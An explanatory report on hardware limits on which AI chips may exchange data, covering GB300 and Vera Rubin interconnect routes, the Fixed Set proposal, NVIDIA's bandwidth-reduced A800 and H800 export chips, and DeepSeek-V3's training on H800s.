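# Enforcing limits on which AI chips may communicate: link ports, network cards or switches

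## Links, network cards and switches: where a limit on chip peers can sit

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) or one of Google's TPUs. One accelerator would need far too long to train a large model, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster, which works as a single machine only while its chips can exchange data very quickly. Some people who work on AI policy therefore suggest that a government that wants to restrict large training runs could leave the chips on sale and restrict the connections between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses such limits alongside location checks, usage reports and licences that a chip needs to run.

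A peer limit is a rule that fixes which other accelerators a chip may exchange data with, or how fast it may do so with chips outside a permitted set. Chips within the set may communicate at full speed. The rule must be built into the accelerator's own ports, the network card beside it, or a switch or box further along. Each of these handles only some of the traffic in a cluster, so the choice between them depends first on the route the data takes.

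### The route of a block of data

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, with four in each of 18 trays. When a GPU sends data to a GPU in another tray, the data leaves through the sending GPU's link controller, the circuit inside the chip that runs its high-speed ports to other accelerators. NVIDIA calls these connections NVLink. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, each GPU has 18 NVLink links, and each link runs over copper at the back of the rack to a different NVSwitch, a chip that joins NVLink ports to one another. The data then goes from the switch to the receiving GPU's link controller without passing through a network card or general-purpose processor. The links give each GPU 1,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of bandwidth, or 900 in each direction, and the whole rack 130 terabytes per second (TB/s). Engineers call this network of links and switches the scale-up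 network.

The rack's NVLink wiring connects only its own 72 GPUs, so when the same block is sent to a GPU in another rack, it leaves the chip over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processors and its add-on devices. A sixteen-lane connection of the current generation, PCIe Gen6, carries roughly 128 GB/s each way. PCIe links the GPU to a network interface card, or NIC. The GB300 has one NIC for each GPU, the ConnectX-8, which NVIDIA markets as a "SuperNIC" because it has tuned the card for traffic between accelerators. The card can read the GPU's memory directly, without a processor copying the data first. It cuts the block into packets and sends them at up to 800 gigabits per second, which is 100 GB/s each way, a ninth of what NVLink offers.

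The packets then travel to a switch on the scale-out network, the slower network that joins servers and racks. NVIDIA supports InfiniBand and Ethernet switches for this rack. The Ethernet model in NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* has 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second each. In a big cluster, the packets go up through two or three layers of these switches and back down, then through the receiving NIC and over PCIe into the second GPU's memory.

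Data can also move between chips by routes other than these two. Each tray has a BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processors and operating system. It carries storage and management traffic over a third network, usually called the front-side or north-south network. The tray's two Grace processors connect to the GPUs over a separate fast link, NVLink-C2C. The ConnectX-8 contains a PCIe switch with 48 lanes. In servers where two GPUs share one of these cards, NVIDIA describes direct transfers between the GPUs through that switch, without sending packets over the network.

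NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the same general layout but is faster. NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU and 216 TB/s per rack, against 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU, all counting both directions. Many articles still give the earlier NVLink targets of 3.6 and 260 TB/s. NVIDIA cut those targets in autumn 2026 while raising the rack's network total from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The scale-up network is therefore about seven times as fast as the scale-out network, down from nine times in the GB300.

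### Why training fills these paths

Developers split a training run across chips in several ways, which move very different amounts of data. Hot Chips' *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a tutorial organised by AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, gives the requirements per GPU package for late 2026. Tensor slicing divides a single matrix multiplication among several GPUs, which must all exchange partial results before any can continue. It needs about 1.8 TB/s in each direction and delays below a microsecond, which in practice confines it to the scale-up network. Pipeline parallelism gives each server a few layers of the model and passes the output of one server to the next, and 200 GB/s is enough for this. Data parallelism runs several complete copies of the model on different portions of the training data. At the end of each pass, the copies must combine their results in an operation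 called AllReduce, so that all of them continue with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This requires from a little over 10 GB/s to 200 GB/s, with delays of up to milliseconds.

Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and NVIDIA trained in 2021, used all three. One copy occupied 280 GPUs in 35 servers. Each server held three layers, split across its eight GPUs. The weights took up 1.06 terabytes, or about 3.8 gigabytes per GPU. With twelve copies running on 3,360 GPUs, a training step took 44.4 seconds. In every step, each GPU had to combine its share of the update with those of its counterparts in the other eleven copies. The run lasted three months.

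Serving a finished model is different because the weights no longer change. An operator may run hundreds of copies, each answering its own users without needing the others. The chips within a copy still exchange a lot of data, since a model too big for one GPU has to be split across several for serving too. Little data enters or leaves a copy beyond requests, answers and some transfers of cached work. Traffic measurements for both kinds of job appear later, with the network-card prototypes.

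This difference makes pods attractive to regulators. A pod is a group of accelerators that communicate freely with each other but face a limit on communication with chips outside the group. If a pod is large enough to hold one copy of a model, the limit hardly affects serving, but a training run that needs many pods has to send its AllReduce traffic across the boundary. However, that traffic is the least demanding of the three kinds, so a boundary a hundred times slower than NVLink could still be fast enough for it.

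### Three forms of peer limit

The strictest form is a list of permitted identities. Each accelerator carries a cryptographic key that proves which chip it is, and it exchanges data only with chips on its list. The Fixed Set proposal, the first case below, uses such a list. A practical weakness of lists is that chips in a large cluster routinely fail and need replacing. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a pod's list can be updated securely enough to admit a replacement without also admitting unauthorized chips.

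A cap on the number of peers is looser than a rule that requires permission for each pairing, because the owner can rearrange a cluster without asking each time. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, chips check one another's identities before exchanging data, and each may communicate with only a limited number of others. A regulator or another trusted body can raise or lower the limit. The chips check the limit periodically and shut down connections when it falls.

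A cap on each chip's peers does not by itself cap the size of the cluster. AllReduce can run around a ring in which every chip exchanges data with just two neighbours, and a ring can have ten thousand members. Limiting the cluster's size requires counting every chip in the connected group. This is difficult for any single component to do, because NICs and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management software can collect information from across the network, and O'Gara and colleagues consider it the easiest option for an operator who wants to comply, but they doubt it would restrain one who doesn't.

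The third form is a cap on bandwidth outside a permitted set of chips. Chips in the set communicate with each other at full speed, but traffic into or out of the set is limited to a low speed. This still allows normal data centre operations, in which accelerators must load training data, save results and answer requests. It is also the form most vulnerable to advances in software, because researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, and a cap that prevents a large training run today may not prevent one in three years.

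These forms of limit can be combined, as in the first of the two schemes in O'Gara and colleagues' paper, which uses a list inside the pod and a bandwidth cap outside it. The second scheme allows a cap on total bandwidth instead of a count of chips.

### The coverage rule

Any limit on chip peers holds only if every usable path between two accelerators crosses the part that enforces it. A path is usable if it is fast enough for the job the limit is supposed to prevent. Monitoring has a similar requirement. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya, covers taps, which are devices that copy traffic so that an inspector can check it later. Every path the inspector cares about needs at least one tap, and a tap at one level of the network misses traffic that stays on the levels below.

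The table below applies the rule to a GB300 cluster. The left-hand column shows four paths from one GPU to another, and each of the other columns gives the result of putting the limit in only one kind of part.

| Path | Link controller | NVSwitch | ConnectX NIC | Scale-out switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU → NVLink → NVSwitch → NVLink → GPU | sees | sees | misses | misses |
| GPU → PCIe → ConnectX → scale-out switch → ConnectX → PCIe → GPU | misses | misses | sees | sees |
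| GPU → Grace processor → GPU, within a tray | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| GPU → Grace processor → BlueField → storage network → BlueField → Grace processor → GPU | misses | misses | misses | sees only if storage traffic shares the switch |

No column covers all four paths. The best argument for putting the limit on the accelerator is that all four paths begin there, but the link controller is only one of the ways data can leave the chip. A rule on NVLink alone leaves PCIe and the connection to the processor open. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner could use the processor as a bridge between chips whose direct links are blocked. They expect this to slow training, and suggest that designers could slow it further by adding delay to PCIe.

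They also suggest that accelerators encrypt everything they send to one another, with a regulator or other authority controlling who gets the keys. The data's route then matters much less, because a chip without the key can't read it. This should work well between accelerators but less well for data sent to the processor, which must receive readable results for the cluster to be useful and can then forward them to anyone. The connection to the processor therefore probably needs a bandwidth cap, even where a list of permitted peers governs the other connections.

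The BlueField-3, in the last row of the table, can handle about 480 gigabits per second, or 60 GB/s. Shared among the four GPUs in a tray, that is up to 15 GB/s each, which is above the low end of the Hot Chips range for data parallelism. If a regulator put a perfect limit into every ConnectX card but not the BlueField, training across racks might well still be practical through the BlueField, provided the storage network had capacity to spare.

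Layers of switches raise the same problem. Two racks that share a bottom-layer switch can exchange data without sending any packets to the layer above, so a limit in the upper layers does not restrict that traffic. One gap may be enough to defeat the limit. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who compromises a handful of devices and uses them as a bridge to carry averaged training updates between pods that are supposed to be separate. This takes less effort than breaking the limit on every chip.

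### Four questions for every case

The part that enforces a peer limit needs to resist tampering, because the most likely attacker is the owner, who keeps the equipment in a locked building and can take as long as necessary. The easiest attack is usually on the firmware, the low-level software that a device stores and runs, because it controls much of what a network card or switch does.

Secure boot is the standard defence. The maker signs each version of the firmware with a private key and fixes the matching public key in the device, together with a small piece of start-up code that nobody can change. At power-on, this code checks the signature and starts the firmware only if the maker signed it. Engineers call the unchangeable part the root of trust because every later check depends on it.

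Attestation lets an outsider find out what a device is running. The device holds its own private key, ideally in a separate security module, and the verifier receives the matching public key in advance. The verifier sends the device a random number. The device takes a fingerprint of its firmware, signs it together with the random number, and sends back the result. A valid signature shows that the response came from that device, and the random number shows that it isn't a recording of an earlier one.

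Both tools have gaps that matter for peer limits. Secure boot protects the code but not necessarily the settings, so a switch with genuine firmware will apply any list of permitted connections its administrator loads, unless the firmware also requires the list to be signed. Attestation covers only the device that responds and does not detect a cable that bypasses it. Neither is much help if an attacker with a good laboratory can extract the private key, and O'Gara and colleagues think designers may have to plan for attackers with the resources of a state.

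Secure boot largely determines which vendor must cooperate. If a device boots only firmware that its maker has signed, a regulator needs the maker's signature to add a new limit to that firmware. If a chip lacks the necessary circuit, its maker has to redesign it. For NVSwitch, nacicankaya found no way for an outsider to modify the chip independently. In a GB300 rack, Nvidia makes the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips, the ConnectX cards and the BlueField. Between racks, operators can buy switches from several suppliers, so a limit there may need the agreement of all of them.

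Where the limit sits affects how easily the owner can swap the part that enforces it for one without the limit. A link controller is part of the accelerator's silicon, so swapping it means buying another accelerator. The ConnectX-8 chips in a GB300 tray sit in pairs on add-on boards, which a technician can replace more easily. A scale-out switch is a separate box with pluggable transceivers and detachable fibres, which NVIDIA recommends because they make installation easier. Making parts hard to swap also makes repairs harder for honest operators, who regularly replace failed ones. It may be better for the accelerators to require attestation from the adjacent card or switch and stop communicating if it fails, though this would again involve the accelerator's maker.

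Some clusters already in service could be fitted with the limit through a firmware update, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that some mechanisms could rely on security features in current devices. Where the data travels over optical fibre, an installer can put an extra box in the line. Retrofitting copper links inside the rack is much harder. Even for a tap, which only has to copy the signal, nacicankaya expects at least a year of lead time before manufacturing could begin, and either the switch maker or the maker of the signal-boosting chips on the cable would have to change its product. A limit that is easy to retrofit also tends to be easy to undo, because the owner can remove an added box as quickly as an inspector can insert it.

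## The Fixed Set proposal: a permitted list enforced by the chip

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, tightened those restrictions with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the same rule, the bureau asked the public for a way to relax them. It wanted chips that buyers could not combine in large numbers to train powerful models, so that it could exempt those chips from the controls.

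The bureau described one possible product, a set of accelerators, general-purpose processors and network cards that a manufacturer would sell together. The set might include 256 accelerators. Its devices would exchange data at high speed, but traffic between the set and outside devices would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. To keep other devices from joining, each device in the set might give the others a cryptographic signature made with a private key stored in its tamperproof silicon. The bureau asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for comments on cost, timing and likely demand.

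A set of that size would have been useful for research but very slow for training the largest models of the time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a footnote on costs, and assumes that an H100, NVIDIA's leading accelerator in 2023, achieves 30% of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 256 H100s would need a little over eight years to train GPT-4. Faster chips would need less time, so a fixed limit on the number of chips allows more computing power with each generation.

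The Bureau of Industry and Security docket lists 41 comments on the rule, which also covered many other issues. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, responded in January 2024 with *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024). The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, welcomed the request for technical solutions and introduced its own project on controls in chips in its reply.

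Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, set out the idea under the name Fixed Set in their January 2024 paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. A Fixed Set is a pod of pre-authorised chips with restricted bandwidth to everything outside the pod. By contrast, NVIDIA slowed the H800 export chip's links to all other chips.

### How a chip would apply the list

Kulp also worked on the 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which outlines how a Fixed Set might operate but leaves several steps open. The first step is to tell each chip which set it belongs to. In the outline, someone assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each to connect only with the others, but the format of the permitted list is undecided.

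The simplest method would be to store every member's public key in every chip. For 256 members, 32-byte keys would take up only 8 kilobytes per chip, but replacing one broken chip would mean changing the list in the 255 others. Alternatively, the maker could sign a certificate for each member that names the chip and its pod, and the other chips would need only the maker's public key to check it. This would make repairs easier, but it would also make cheating easier, because anyone who stole the maker's signing key could add chips to a pod without touching the existing ones.

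The chip must then recognise its peers. Two chips can challenge each other as in attestation, but the sending chip has to identify the final recipient of its data. In a GB300 rack, the cable from each GPU leads to an NVSwitch, and the data may be going to any of the other 71 GPUs, so marking some ports as trusted isn't enough.

A check at the start of a connection also doesn't stop an owner from letting a genuine member answer the challenge and then diverting the data to a different chip. Encryption prevents this if the two members agree on a secret key while they prove their identities. The H100 has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic for a single GPU. O'Gara and colleagues think NVLink ports would probably need similar circuits, and NVIDIA has since advertised protection for NVLink traffic in its Blackwell generation. For chips without these circuits, O'Gara and colleagues suggest repeating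 the identity check at random times, which they expect to be less secure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related design in which a processor guarding each chip can ask an outside authority for approval and keys before data moves.

When the recipient is not on the permitted list, the chip has to slow the traffic rather than block it. O'Gara and colleagues don't specify a circuit for this. Network equipment commonly does it by counting bytes against an allowance that refills at a fixed rate, and holding data back whenever the allowance runs out.

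The bureau's version makes counting harder because its 1 GB/s limit applies to the whole set, and no accelerator has a count of what the other 255 have sent. The maker could give each accelerator an equal share, slightly under 4 megabytes per second, or route all outside traffic through one gateway device that counts for the whole set. A gateway would probably be simpler to build, but the accelerators would no longer enforce the limit themselves.

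In the last part of the outline, chips would test for tampering, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they found any. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an outsider could confirm from a distance that a pod is intact, and how different kinds of device should identify one another. The second question matters for the bureau's version because its sets include processors and network cards. Including these parts has the large advantage of bringing the PCIe and processor routes inside the boundary.

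### Sending 140 GB across the boundary

Suppose that two pods are training copies of a model with 70 billion parameters. After each step they need to exchange gradients, the numbers that say how to adjust each parameter. At two bytes each, these come to 140 GB. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink, so the transfer times are:

- inside the set: 140 GB ÷ 450 GB/s ≈ 0.31 seconds
- outside the set: 140 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 140 seconds

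The outside transfer takes 450 times as long. If many pods combine their gradients in a ring, each sends nearly twice as much, and the time approaches 280 seconds. A cap in only one direction would still slow the exchange, because every pod both sends and receives.

These figures assume a cap on the set as a whole. If each of the 256 accelerators had its own allowance of 1 GB/s, they could divide the gradients among themselves and send all the pieces at once. Each would send about 0.55 GB, and the exchange would take about 0.55 seconds, so the limit would do very little. The bureau's text is fairly clear that the cap applies to the product or set, but later summaries are less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the proposal as restricting inter-chip communication outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s, which a regulator could read as a cap on the whole set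 or on each accelerator.

Even a cap on the whole set slows training by much less than a factor of 450, because the chips spend most of an ordinary step computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each pod processes four million tokens per step, 256 H100s running at 30% of their peak need about 22 seconds. Waiting another 140 seconds for the exchange makes the step roughly seven times as long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that limits of this kind should make large training runs take about 100 times longer. In this example, that would require a cap of about 65 megabytes per second.

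The owner can also exchange gradients less often. If each pod took 100 steps between exchanges, it would compute for about 37 minutes and then wait 140 seconds, adding roughly 6% to the training time. The pods' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the method has to combine them without losing much quality. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites work by Douillard and colleagues that achieved comparable model performance with less bandwidth. Ansari reports that start-ups have used decentralised methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

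### Tampering, cooperation and replacement

A limit built into the accelerator is hard to remove because the owner can't unplug it, and it stays with the chip when the chip is resold. The main weakness is that if an owner extracts one member's private key, a device outside the pod can pose as that member and receive data at full speed. One such device per pod could be enough to bridge the pods.

Past attempts to protect secrets inside processors are not encouraging. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a protected area of the processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the computer's owner. Researchers repeatedly found ways around its protections, including the Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe attacks. Ansari therefore argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, instead of hardware that nobody can break into. This might work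 under a treaty with regular inspections. It offers less for the bureau's original purpose, because signs of tampering don't help if a chip disappears into an uncooperative country and no inspector ever sees it.

The accelerator's maker must cooperate from early in the design. If a set includes processors and network cards from other companies, those companies must take part too. Ansari cites *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimates that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

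To escape the limit by replacing chips, an owner has to obtain unrestricted accelerators. Replacing failed chips is harder to handle. The seller could include spares in the original list, but the owner would then have more working accelerators than the limit is meant to allow, unless the spares stayed disabled until another chip failed. A chip that seems to have failed may still work, so the maker would need to get it back, or at least cancel its key, before activating a spare.

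### Firmware for chips already sold

A complete Fixed Set probably needs newly designed chips, but some of its parts already exist. According to Ansari, the RAND paper notes that the H100 has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, secure boot that checks for signed firmware, and support for remote attestation. The chip also has counters that track traffic over NVLink and PCIe. NVIDIA could write firmware that contains a signed list of peers, checks the identity of other GPUs and uses the counters to detect heavy outside traffic.

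This version would be considerably weaker. A counter of total NVLink traffic doesn't distinguish chips in the set from chips outside it. Ansari also considers the existing counters a poor defence against a determined owner, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces. And the H100 lacks the NVLink encryption that would tie the data to an approved recipient, so the firmware would have to rely on repeated identity checks.

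Getting the owner to install the firmware may be even harder. Secure boot accepts firmware that NVIDIA has signed, including the version on the chip today. A maker can prevent a return to old firmware by permanently recording the new version number in the chip, but this works only after the owner has installed the update. An owner who wants to evade the limit can decline to install it.

NVIDIA could block its future software from running on GPUs with old firmware, and a regulator could demand attestation from every data centre it licenses. Both measures would put pressure on large commercial operators, who want new software and deal regularly with the authorities. They would have little effect on an owner of smuggled chips who is content with existing software. A firmware Fixed Set is therefore better for helping cooperative operators prove compliance than for controlling chips that an adversary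 already has.

### Later assessments

Since the RAND paper appeared, the most common criticism has been that advances in training software will make the limit obsolete. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects modest near-term benefits, especially from limits on infrastructure that governments can introduce quickly. It considers the long-term value increasingly questionable, partly because distributed training is improving and partly because regulators would struggle to detect an owner who splits one job into many. It recommends using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit the total amount of computation.

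*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes enforcing the limit in the networking equipment instead of the accelerator. Inspectors could then check the limit with security cameras and special network devices, without seeing the developer's algorithms, weights or data. The pods could also be much smaller than the bureau's 256 accelerators, because about ten chips are enough to run some of the best models. A pod of eight H100s, however, would be too small to train Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, or even to run it in its standard format. The model's weights need 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory.

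In a taxonomy published in April 2026, Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari gives networking restrictions in the chip itself the lowest rating, speculative, meaning that they have no clear path to implementation. Limits on cluster size in external infrastructure are rated near-term, meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari adds that researchers have published no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing other legitimate supercomputing.

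The low rating for chips seems to reflect how little design work exists more than how difficult the circuits would be. Ansari rates off-switches built into the chip one step higher, at "requires R&D", although they also need new silicon. The researcher James Petrie has worked out the off-switch circuits in detail, down to the number of transistors in each block, whereas O'Gara and colleagues only outline the Fixed Set. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so the ratings would not reflect a private prototype at a chip maker.

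*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that most current proposals are too rigid, and proposes chips that normally run at full speed and slow down by degrees when someone needs to intervene. A Fixed Set already slows outside traffic without stopping it, but its boundary stays where the seller put it, even if the owner later gets permission for a larger training run. O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap would solve this by letting a regulator change the limit after the sale. That requires remote control of the chip, the feature chip makers are most likely to resist.

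### Whether chip makers would build it

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a public statement in August 2025 that the company's GPUs do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them. Chinese regulators had questioned NVIDIA shortly before about possible back doors in its H20 chip. Reber argued that such controls would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993 and in which researchers later found flaws. He distinguished built-in controls from optional software that users install knowingly, such as tools for finding a lost phone.

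A basic Fixed Set is not a kill switch in the usual sense, because the buyer knows about the limit before paying and nobody can tighten it or turn the chip off remotely. This makes it milder than Offline Licensing, the other scheme in the RAND paper, under which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. But Reber's security argument still partly applies. If chips shut down when they detect tampering, an attacker could trigger the shutdown deliberately, and a false alarm could stop an entire pod. An adjustable cap would add the risk that someone steals the regulator's key or that a government uses it for political pressure. Ansari regards this concentration of power as the main objection to remote disablement. To address it, Petrie and colleagues propose requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments.

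Supporters of built-in mechanisms made a commercial case for them before NVIDIA's statement. *Secure, Governable Chips* argues that export controls must be broad to work on their own, and that this hurts American firms and encourages other countries to build supply chains without them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that companies could sell to more countries if governments could reliably check where chips were and what they were doing. They also think chip makers might want some of these controls. NVIDIA's terms of service, for example, forbid certain uses of its gaming GPUs in data centres, but some customers have connected large numbers of them for AI training anyway. The bureau's 2023 request also relied on a commercial incentive, since a company that built the limit into its product could have sold it without the usual restrictions.

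The Chip Security Act would use a legal requirement instead. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House the same month. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips for export. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. The bill does not limit which chips may communicate, but it would have the department study whether to require further security mechanisms, which could include a peer limit.

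## The A800 and H800: link bandwidth cut at the factory

From late 2022 until October 2023, NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with NVLink bandwidth reduced to satisfy an export rule. They are the only case in which a chip maker met a legal limit in the accelerator's own link ports and sold the result at commercial scale. The limit was far simpler than a Fixed Set because it slowed NVLink traffic to every other chip equally, so it needed no keys, lists or identity checks.

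### A threshold for all inputs and outputs

In August 2022, the US government barred NVIDIA from selling the A100 and H100 to customers in China without a licence, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2023) reported that NVIDIA had expected about $400 million in quarterly sales there, which the ban put at risk.

The Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a general rule in October. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 GB/s, counting all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions except the connections to its working memory.

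Because the rule counted every port, a maker couldn't comply by moving capacity from NVLink to PCIe, as it could under a limit on NVLink alone. But the rule let the maker choose which ports to slow, and it didn't limit how many chips a buyer could connect.

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. A chip slowed only by a software setting that customers could reverse would therefore still have needed a licence. The bureau was less strict about measurement, taking the transfer rate to be the highest figure the maker gave in a manual or brochure.

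### Eight links

NVIDIA confirmed the A800 in early November 2022. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, described it as the first reported attempt by a US chip company to make an advanced processor for China that complied with the new US export controls. According to the Lenovo Press guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differed from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, which fell from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023. Early press reports put its link speed at about 300 GB/s, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained on thousands of H800s, reports 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100.

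The next table adds up the bandwidth as the 2022 rule required. The computing scores use each chip's peak speed at 16 bits.

| Chip | Computing score | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) | Total (GB/s) | Over both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 64 | 664 | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 64 | 464 | no |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | no |

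NVIDIA could have escaped the rule on either count. For the H100, though, getting below the computing threshold would have meant giving up more than two thirds of the chip's speed. Cutting the links left the computing speed that matters for AI untouched. (The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI training hardly does.)

NVIDIA seems to have cut the number of links rather than the speed of each one. NVIDIA (2019) is a guide to Fabric Manager, the software that sets up NVSwitches, and the company has kept it up to date. Its setup instructions for A800 servers are exactly the same as for A100 servers, and the only difference it lists is the number of NVLinks per GPU. The guide is less definite about the H800, for which the number "might be different". An A100 has 12 links and an H100 has 18, each with a bandwidth of 50 GB/s. At that speed, eight links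 provide 400 GB/s.

The rule allowed more than eight links. An A800 with ten would have totalled 564 GB/s, and an H800 with nine, 578 GB/s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility at the time that NVIDIA was leaving room to sell a 500 GB/s model the following year.

### Fuses, firmware or packaging

A maker can reduce a chip's links in at least three ways. It can blow fuses, tiny connections in the silicon that the chip reads when it starts and that software can't restore. It can use signed firmware that leaves some of the links off, which makes the limit about as strong as secure boot. Or it can leave the contacts for those links unconnected in the chip's package or on the circuit board, so an owner would have to rebuild the part to restore the links.

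Public sources do not establish which of these NVIDIA used. The company told reporters that the A800 met the US test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which closely follows the rule's wording. When the H800 came out, NVIDIA declined to say exactly how it differed from the H100, according to Data Center Dynamics. HotHardware guessed that NVIDIA used a lock like the one it had put on some gaming cards to slow cryptocurrency mining, but offered no evidence.

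The A800 was almost certainly existing A100 silicon with some of its links disabled. NVIDIA said that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, and the ban on the A100 came only that August, which left too little time to design and manufacture a new chip of this size. HotHardware quoted an analyst at CCS Insight who also thought it looked like a repackaged A100.

According to NVIDIA's guide, Fabric Manager works with the GPU driver to start the links between the GPUs and the switches in servers of the A800's generation. Both programs run on the owner's machine, where the owner can alter or replace them. If only these programs had kept the extra links off, NVIDIA could hardly have claimed that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. The lock is therefore probably in the chip, its signed firmware or its packaging.

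There seems to be no public report of anyone restoring the missing links on an A800 or H800. This is only weak evidence that the lock holds, since an owner who succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. Locks that exist only in driver software have a worse record. On some consumer graphics cards, a modified driver was enough to restore direct transfers between GPUs that the maker's driver had blocked.

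### Why the bureau dropped the measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed link bandwidth from its thresholds in October 2023, after one year. Its press release for the new rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributes the change to public comments, recent technical developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The bureau wrote in the rule itself that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside them.

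Under the new rule, a data-centre chip with a computing score of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slow its links were. This covered both the A800 and the H800. The bureau also added a threshold for performance density, which is the computing score divided by the area of the chip. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The bureau feared that buyers could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

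In one reply to commenters, printed in the same rule, the bureau says it kept the transfer-rate measure. That is probably a mistake, because the new thresholds do not include it.

Fortune (2024) wrote that the update closed a loophole and forced NVIDIA to redevelop its products again. Lenovo withdrew its A800 products on 26 October 2023, nine days after the announcement.

The problem was that a chip with 400 GB/s of NVLink was still very good for training. The bureau gave no reason suggesting that NVIDIA's lock had failed. It also still wanted to limit links, and in the same rule it requested what became the Fixed Set.

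The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) again requires applicants to declare a chip's link bandwidth, but sets no limit on it. The rule allows case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, with a computing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the declared figures, which it can do by testing a sample from each batch. If the bureau reintroduced a limit on link bandwidth, it could use these confirmed figures instead of relying on the manufacturer's published specifications.

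### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The best public evidence of how the bandwidth cut affected training comes from DeepSeek, which released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The company described the training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and gave more detail on the hardware in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

The cluster had 2,048 H800s in 256 servers of eight. NVLink and NVSwitch connected the GPUs within each server. NVLink's 400 GB/s counts both directions, so each GPU could send 200 GB/s, of which DeepSeek achieved about 160. Data travelled between servers over InfiniBand. Each server had eight network cards, one for each GPU, and each card carried 400 gigabits per second. That is 50 GB/s, or about 40 after allowing for delays and small messages.

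*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* presents the eight cards as compensation for the slower NVLink, but NVIDIA's own DGX H100 server, which has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink, also comes with eight 400-gigabit cards for its GPUs. The export rule had not restricted the connection through these cards.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses eight of them, plus one more that all tokens share. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to its experts, often in other servers, and the results had to come back.

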